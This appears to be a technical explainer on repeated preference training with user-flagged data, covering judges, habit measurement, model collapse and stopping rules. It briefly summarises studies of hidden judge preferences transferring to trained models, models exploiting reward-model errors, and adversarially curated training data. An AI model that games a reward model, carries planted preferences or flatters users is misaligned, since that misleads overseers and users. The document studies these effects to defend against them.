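People should write the approved responses, or edit them with instructions to remove anything unnecessary, because replacements that a reviewer has only accepted could contain the same habit and hide the effect. At three minutes each, 2,000 responses would take 100 hours, which makes this the most expensive part of the plan. The developer should also measure habits after the full-size run, because a run on 2,000 pairs may stop much further from the target.

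The developer should repeat both runs with several seeds, pairing each run on replacements with a baseline run that uses the same seed and order of prompts. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on scores from a judge told or trained to love a particular animal, and compared each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal. The movement common to both runs varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the signal they were looking for, so it could have hidden that signal if they hadn't paired the runs.

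The number of pairs of runs needed is roughly:

n = 7.84 × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs, d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% threshold. If s is 4 points and d is 5, n is about 5, but 7 or 8 would be safer because a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of s. Testing a long list of habits calls for a stricter threshold, which requires more runs.

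An average can also hide an occasional bad run. If a recipe amplifies a habit in a quarter of runs, as in Roe and colleagues' repeats, there is a 24% chance that none of five runs will amplify it. Repeated runs test the recipe, so the developer also has to test the model it will release.

**The judge should come from a different model family than the generator.** A program should count whatever it can, such as words per sentence or stock openings, and a model should judge the rest. A judge related to the generator may overlook the style they share. Separate families may also help during training. Kim and Choi found that a judge's hidden preference reached the trained model in 17 of 46 experiments, mostly as a small shift in probabilities, but they detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family. This doesn't prove that such a judge is safe, so people should still check a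 sample of its scores.

**The right prompts and thresholds depend on the habit.** Roe and colleagues' threshold of 15 points makes sense for a trait as obvious as bliss, but it would miss the 11-point rise in praise in the example above. Their 12 prompts per trait are also too few to estimate a rate. With 1,000 unrelated prompts, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points from sampling alone.

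The prompts should include long conversations and users who challenge correct answers. The developer should run them with the system prompt used in training, with the one users will get, and with no system prompt. Before training, the developer should write down how large a rise in each habit would stop the release.

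## Deciding whether to repeat the process on the new model's outputs

People will flag the new model's answers too, and the developer can use those flags to build new pairs and train again. Another round can fix faults that the last one missed or introduced, but the model then learns from text that depends on its own earlier training. Most research on this concerns model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety when developers repeatedly train models on model-generated data.

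### The 2024 collapse experiments

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the original articles, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

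The researchers measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When each artificial dataset replaced the one before, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points in later models. It worsened only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round.

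In a published example, the prompt is about who designed English church towers. The first model continues with a muddled passage on Revival architecture, and the ninth-generation model lists jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some text that it would almost never have produced.

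The models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Beam search discards unlikely text before training, so the experiment mixes losses due to chance with a form of selection. The prompts came from human-written articles, so human prompts alone don't prevent collapse.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers rarely discard old data. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, and they then trained a fresh model either on the new dataset alone or on all the data so far.

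Each generation of the model got worse at predicting the original kind of story when new stories replaced the old ones, but predictions stayed as good or improved when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. The larger dataset explains only part of the benefit, because models trained on an equally large collection without the older stories still got worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the original data came from models. The benefit came from keeping a fixed source of data, which didn't have to be written by humans.

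Gerstgrasser and colleagues also calculated the error for linear regression, where each round fits a line to data generated from the previous line. The table gives the error as a multiple of its value after the first round.

| Round | New data replace old | New data replace old, and each batch is larger | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

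When the developer keeps all the data, round i contributes only 1/i of the total so far, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the middle column, the error grows without limit, like the logarithm of the number of rounds.

In an experiment with images of faces, error rose slowly even with the data kept, and the later models stopped producing details such as glasses.

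### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Much of the disagreement has been about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, which shares authors with the reply, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Its authors called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

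Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare content is a real threat. They consider pretraining on web data, where old text stays available. A developer who builds new preference pairs each round and discards the previous set is closer to the case they call unrealistic.

For linear regression, *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that error grows without limit with probability one when new data replace the old, and that keeping all the data prevents this, also with probability one. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs admittedly artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast despite accumulation.

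A bounded error can still make the model worse. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a regression setting, a larger training set may stop improving the model if as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

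The kind of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, in a single round of pretraining, mixing rephrased text with natural text helped, while textbook-style text written from scratch often hurt. This is mildly encouraging for developers who revise flagged responses instead of writing new ones, although pretraining is very different from training on preference pairs.

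### Losing variety by chance

For one kind of prompt, let V be the chance that two random responses from the model are of different kinds. Suppose the developer draws n responses and fits the next model to their frequencies. On average, the variety becomes:

V_new = (1 − 1/n) × V

To see why, pick two responses from the sample at random, putting the first back before picking again. With probability 1/n, both picks are the same response. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as any two responses from the old model.

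With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the variety on average, and half is gone after 69 rounds (0.99^69 = 0.50). With n = 20,000, losing half takes almost 14,000 rounds. But n counts only the responses that carry the relevant information. If a dataset of 20,000 contains five responses about a rare drug interaction, those five lose half their variety in about three rounds.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) reached a matching result for individual words in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. They found that the number of rounds before a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text.

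Keeping the earlier samples almost stops this loss. Round i then multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/(n × i²), which is the regression result in another form. With n = 100, the total loss stays below 1.7% however many rounds the developer runs.

### Losing variety by selection

Now suppose the developer drops every flagged response and trains the next model to imitate the rest. If people flag response y with probability f(y), then after t rounds:

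p_t(y) ∝ p_0(y) × (1 − f(y))^t

Suppose two equally good responses start out equally common, but people flag one 5% of the time and the other 10%, perhaps because the second is a little blunter. Each round multiplies the second response's weight, relative to the first, by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. After 30 rounds, its relative weight has fallen to about a fifth of what it was, and its share of the two has fallen from 50% to 16%.

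More data doesn't slow this loss of variety. With 20,000 responses a round, chance would remove about 0.15% of the variety in 30 rounds, while selection removes 45% in this example. A developer who sees variety fall on a large dataset should therefore suspect selection first.

Preference training can do the same thing much faster than filtering. When the chosen responses are the model's own fresh answers, the target distribution multiplies each response's weight by f(y)^(−1/β), where f(y) is the response's flag rate. If two responses have flag rates of 5% and 10%, the target for one round at β = 0.1 multiplies the weight of the first relative to the second by 2^10, or 1,024. Real runs stop well short of that target, but filtering would need more than 120 rounds to produce the same change.

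### When people pick winners

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a more hopeful version of selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A model produces K samples, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the samples people picked. Image generators collect such data when they offer four pictures and the user enlarges one.

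The theorem assumes that everyone's choices follow one fixed reward r, and that a person picks each sample with a probability proportional to e^r, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to K options. It also assumes that the reward has an upper limit and that each new model fits its data perfectly. For very large K, one round gives:

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × e^r(y)

The average of e^r rises in every round, by an amount at least proportional to its variance, until all the remaining responses have the highest reward available at the start. Under those assumptions, training on picked winners therefore satisfies the pickers' preferences as far as possible. After t rounds, the model matches one trained by standard reinforcement learning from human feedback with β = 1/t, so each extra round has the effect of weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

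Repeating the process reduces the variety of the model's outputs. In one experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, a classifier stood in for the human and preferred aeroplanes. The model ended up producing almost nothing else. In another, the classifier picked the pictures it was most confident about, whatever their class. The class proportions still grew more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

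Mixing in data from the original source limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of that source as long as picked samples make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates each sample is picked from. When people choose the best of four, that means less than a quarter.

### When people only reject

The filtering formula is the winner-picking formula with reward log(1 − f(y)), so repeated filtering maximises the chance that nobody flags the response.

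Avoiding flags is a much poorer goal than it may sound. Repeated filtering doesn't distinguish between responses that nobody flags, so an excellent answer and a tolerable one keep their old proportions. It also favors answers with faults that people miss. If 4% of users flag a correct but unwelcome answer about ibuprofen, and 2% flag a pleasant answer with a subtle mistake, 30 rounds of filtering almost double the odds of the mistaken answer over the correct one. People who choose the better of two answers can make the same error, but they at least have to compare them.

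When a generator writes replacements, its preferences come in as well, and the theorem says nothing about whether anyone shares them.

### What repeated preference training aims at

The effect of repeating DPO depends on which model each round starts from and uses as its reference. Suppose people flag answers from the latest model, and the same model writes the chosen responses. Its probabilities then cancel out, as before, so the pairs reflect only how often people flag each response. If every round starts from the original model and uses it as the reference, the target is therefore the same each time. If each round starts from the previous round's model and uses that as the reference, the changes compound, and t rounds at β have the same target distribution as one round at β/t.

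In the earlier example, people flagged warnings with praise slightly less often than plain ones (4% against 5%). At β = 1, this difference raises the odds of praise by a factor of 1.25. Over five rounds, the odds rise by a factor of 1.25^5, or about 3, if each round continues from the last, but by a factor of only 1.25 if each round restarts.

This also means a developer can pool the pairs from every round, as long as both responses in each pair come from the same model. Pooling doesn't change the target, and old flagged responses are less likely to cause squeezing because many of them are still probable under the restarted model. Pairing an old model's flagged responses with the newest model's answers breaks the cancellation, and restarting then gives no such protection, as the earlier formula for restarted runs showed. Nobody seems to have tested pooling and restarting together on flagged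 data.

A separate generator with fixed habits behaves differently. Suppose each round continues from the last model, people flag that model's latest answers, and the flags are unrelated to praise. Each round then moves the model's log-odds of praise by k times the remaining log-odds gap between the model and the generator. If the model praises 30% of the time, the generator praises 60% of the time, and k is 0.5, the model's rate rises to 45%, then 52%, and settles at 60%. If k is above 2, each round overshoots by more than the last, and the model swings between almost always and almost never praising. Training each round to the optimum makes k equal to 1/β, or 10 at the usual β of 0.1, so real runs avoid these swings only because they are short.

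### Oscillation and collapse in theory

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed repeated training when people compare pairs of responses. They worked mainly with the DPO variant IPO and reached similar conclusions for DPO itself. Each round follows this rule:

π_next(y) ∝ π_reference(y) × e^(s × w(y))

Here w(y) is the chance that y beats a random response from the sampling source, and s is the strength of the update. The paper calls this strength β, which works in the opposite direction to DPO's β. The setting α controls how closely the reference model follows the latest model, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for the latest model itself. The setting λ is the share of samples that come from the latest model.

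If people agree on a consistent ranking and α = 1, the advantages add up each round until the model gives only the top response. With α below 1, the model stops short of that, but it gets closer as s × λ / (1 − α) grows. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.95 makes this quantity ten times as large.

If preferences form a cycle, the model may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The model then oscillates if α² + 0.053 × (s × λ)² is above 1, which happens once s × λ passes 1.9 when α = 0.9, and always when α = 1.

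Chen and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations built from human ratings of four responses per prompt, with 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 consistent ones. They didn't train a language model, and they built the cycles by comparing different pairs on different qualities, such as helpfulness for one pair and brevity for another.

For flagged responses, the collapse result matters more than the cycles. Each response has a single flag rate, so flags rank responses consistently and can't form a cycle unless people's standards change between rounds. But a reviser could create a cycle if it turns blunt answers into warm ones, warm answers into formal ones, and formal answers back into blunt ones.

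Retraining a filter on the new model's outputs can reinforce the filter's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) studied this problem in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, where developers retrain the reward model on data from the latest language model. The language model learns to produce poor answers that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those answers strengthens the same errors. The researchers prevented this by penalizing the language model's influence over the reward model, and they tested the penalty in controlled settings and on a model with 1 billion parameters.

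### Several models and changing people

The generator may have learned from the developer's earlier models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on each other's outputs. A larger share of human-picked data improves a single model's alignment with the people doing the picking, but with two models it can weaken or even reverse that alignment, because the change passes through the other model and returns in a different form. The pair still stabilizes if both models use enough real data.

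In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) extended the analysis to networks of models and found that sharing data makes the models more alike. If this happens among commercial models, a judge from another company will gradually become a less independent check.

People's tastes can also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever the model produced. When the model was trained only on the users' picks and the users started out liking aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users started out liking cats, the pictures shifted towards cats instead. When 90% of the training data came from a balanced reference set, the pictures stayed close to balanced in both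 cases.

The drift in tastes probably played a small part in that result. Users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, and their initial preference for one class was already as strong as the set-up allowed. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the effect of selection than for the effect of changing tastes.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn them again, which narrows the range of views and may entrench false ones. It offers some evidence from real users' messages in WildChat, where the variety of ideas dropped suddenly and lastingly after new versions of GPT came out. A new version may also have attracted different users or encouraged different tasks, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the model changed anyone's mind.

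The practical danger in training on flags is that f(y) changes. Users who get used to praise may stop noticing it, or start flagging answers that lack it. The number of flags could then fall from round to round without the answers improving.

### Verification as a defence

Filtering the generated data can prevent collapse even when the filter makes mistakes. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) showed this for two tasks, calculating matrix eigenvalues and summarising news. Training on unfiltered model output made models worse at both, and selecting the better outputs prevented the decline.

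A filter's errors also accumulate over rounds. Suppose the earlier judge, which is slightly biased towards praise, accepts 90% of answers that contain praise and 80% of those that don't. If each new model imitates the accepted answers, the odds of praise more than triple in 10 rounds and rise 34-fold in 30. A filter that improves the first round can therefore do harm by the tenth. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) separates short-term gains from long-term effects for the same reason. For linear regression, it finds that even the short-term gain depends on the amount of synthetic data and on the filter's bias and selectivity.

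Mixing in original data may not make up for a bad filter. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attacker manipulated which images entered the training set, and adding a limited amount of real data didn't protect the model.

### How far the collapse results transfer

Nearly all of these experiments trained models to imitate data, and preference training differs in ways that could help or hurt. DPO starts from a working model and changes it only through the differences between the two responses in each pair, so the model won't necessarily lose a drug interaction just because no pair mentions it. The 1 − 1/n formula assumes that each model learns everything from its sample, so it probably overstates how much content outside the pairs is lost by chance. Squeezing could still make that content rarer.

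Selection is a greater worry than imitation, because DPO raises differences to the power 1/β, whereas imitation copies them once. This is consistent with Roe and colleagues' experiments, in which repeated DPO amplified some traits that supervised training usually left unchanged. The finding that keeping old data prevents collapse probably applies best to the supervised parts of training. It applies to preference pairs only if the old pairs still train the model toward something the developer wants.

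### Choosing the number of rounds

One round is a sensible default. A second is worthwhile if people still find an important fault in the new model's outputs and their flags clearly identify it. If the remaining flags are mostly about taste, another round will mainly amplify small differences in how often people object.

A developer who plans several rounds without restarting should divide the strength of training among them. Five rounds at β = 0.5 are meant to produce the same total change as one round at β = 0.1, provided each round uses the latest model's own answers and fresh flags on that model. The developer can then check the model after each fifth of the change.

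Restarting from the original model and training on pooled pairs is safer, and it takes little extra compute at the scale of most preference training. The main drawback is that the restarted model must relearn every earlier correction, so the pool has to be large enough to cover them all.

Each round should include prompts from new users and keep some of the earliest ones, in case people's questions have narrowed. The developer should also add human-approved answers through a supervised term in the loss. The experiments don't support any single proportion. Shumailov and colleagues saw little degradation with 10% real data, but in Wei and colleagues' image experiments, four protected classes fell below their 8% minimum even though a balanced reference set made up half the data.

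The content of the reference data can matter more than their share. When Wei and colleagues chose reference images to favour the classes at risk, a 33% share was enough to keep all four above the minimum. For the ibuprofen model, a few hundred approved answers about uncommon drug interactions would probably protect rare knowledge better than thousands of answers to everyday questions.

The stopping limits in this table are starting points that a developer should adjust before the first round, since no study has established the right values for flagged data.

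| Measure | How to take it | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Reviewers judge the old and new models' answers to unseen prompts, without knowing which is which | The new model has no fewer faults |
| Variety | Sample 20 answers to each of 500 fixed prompts and count how often two answers differ in kind | V is more than 5% below the original model's |
| Rare content | Ask questions that few users ask but that have known answers | Accuracy falls by more than run-to-run noise |
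| Habits | Repeat the earlier habit tests | Any habit passes its preset limit |
| People's standards | Have reviewers judge the same 200 old answers every round | Their verdicts on those answers shift |

Every round's model should be compared with the original model. If variety falls by 4% in each round, a 5% limit on the change since the previous round will never stop the process, even though the model will have lost 18% of its variety after five rounds.

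A shift in the last row means that new flags no longer measure what the old ones did, not that the model has become worse. The developer should stop pooling the two and find out why people's standards have changed before training on any more flags.
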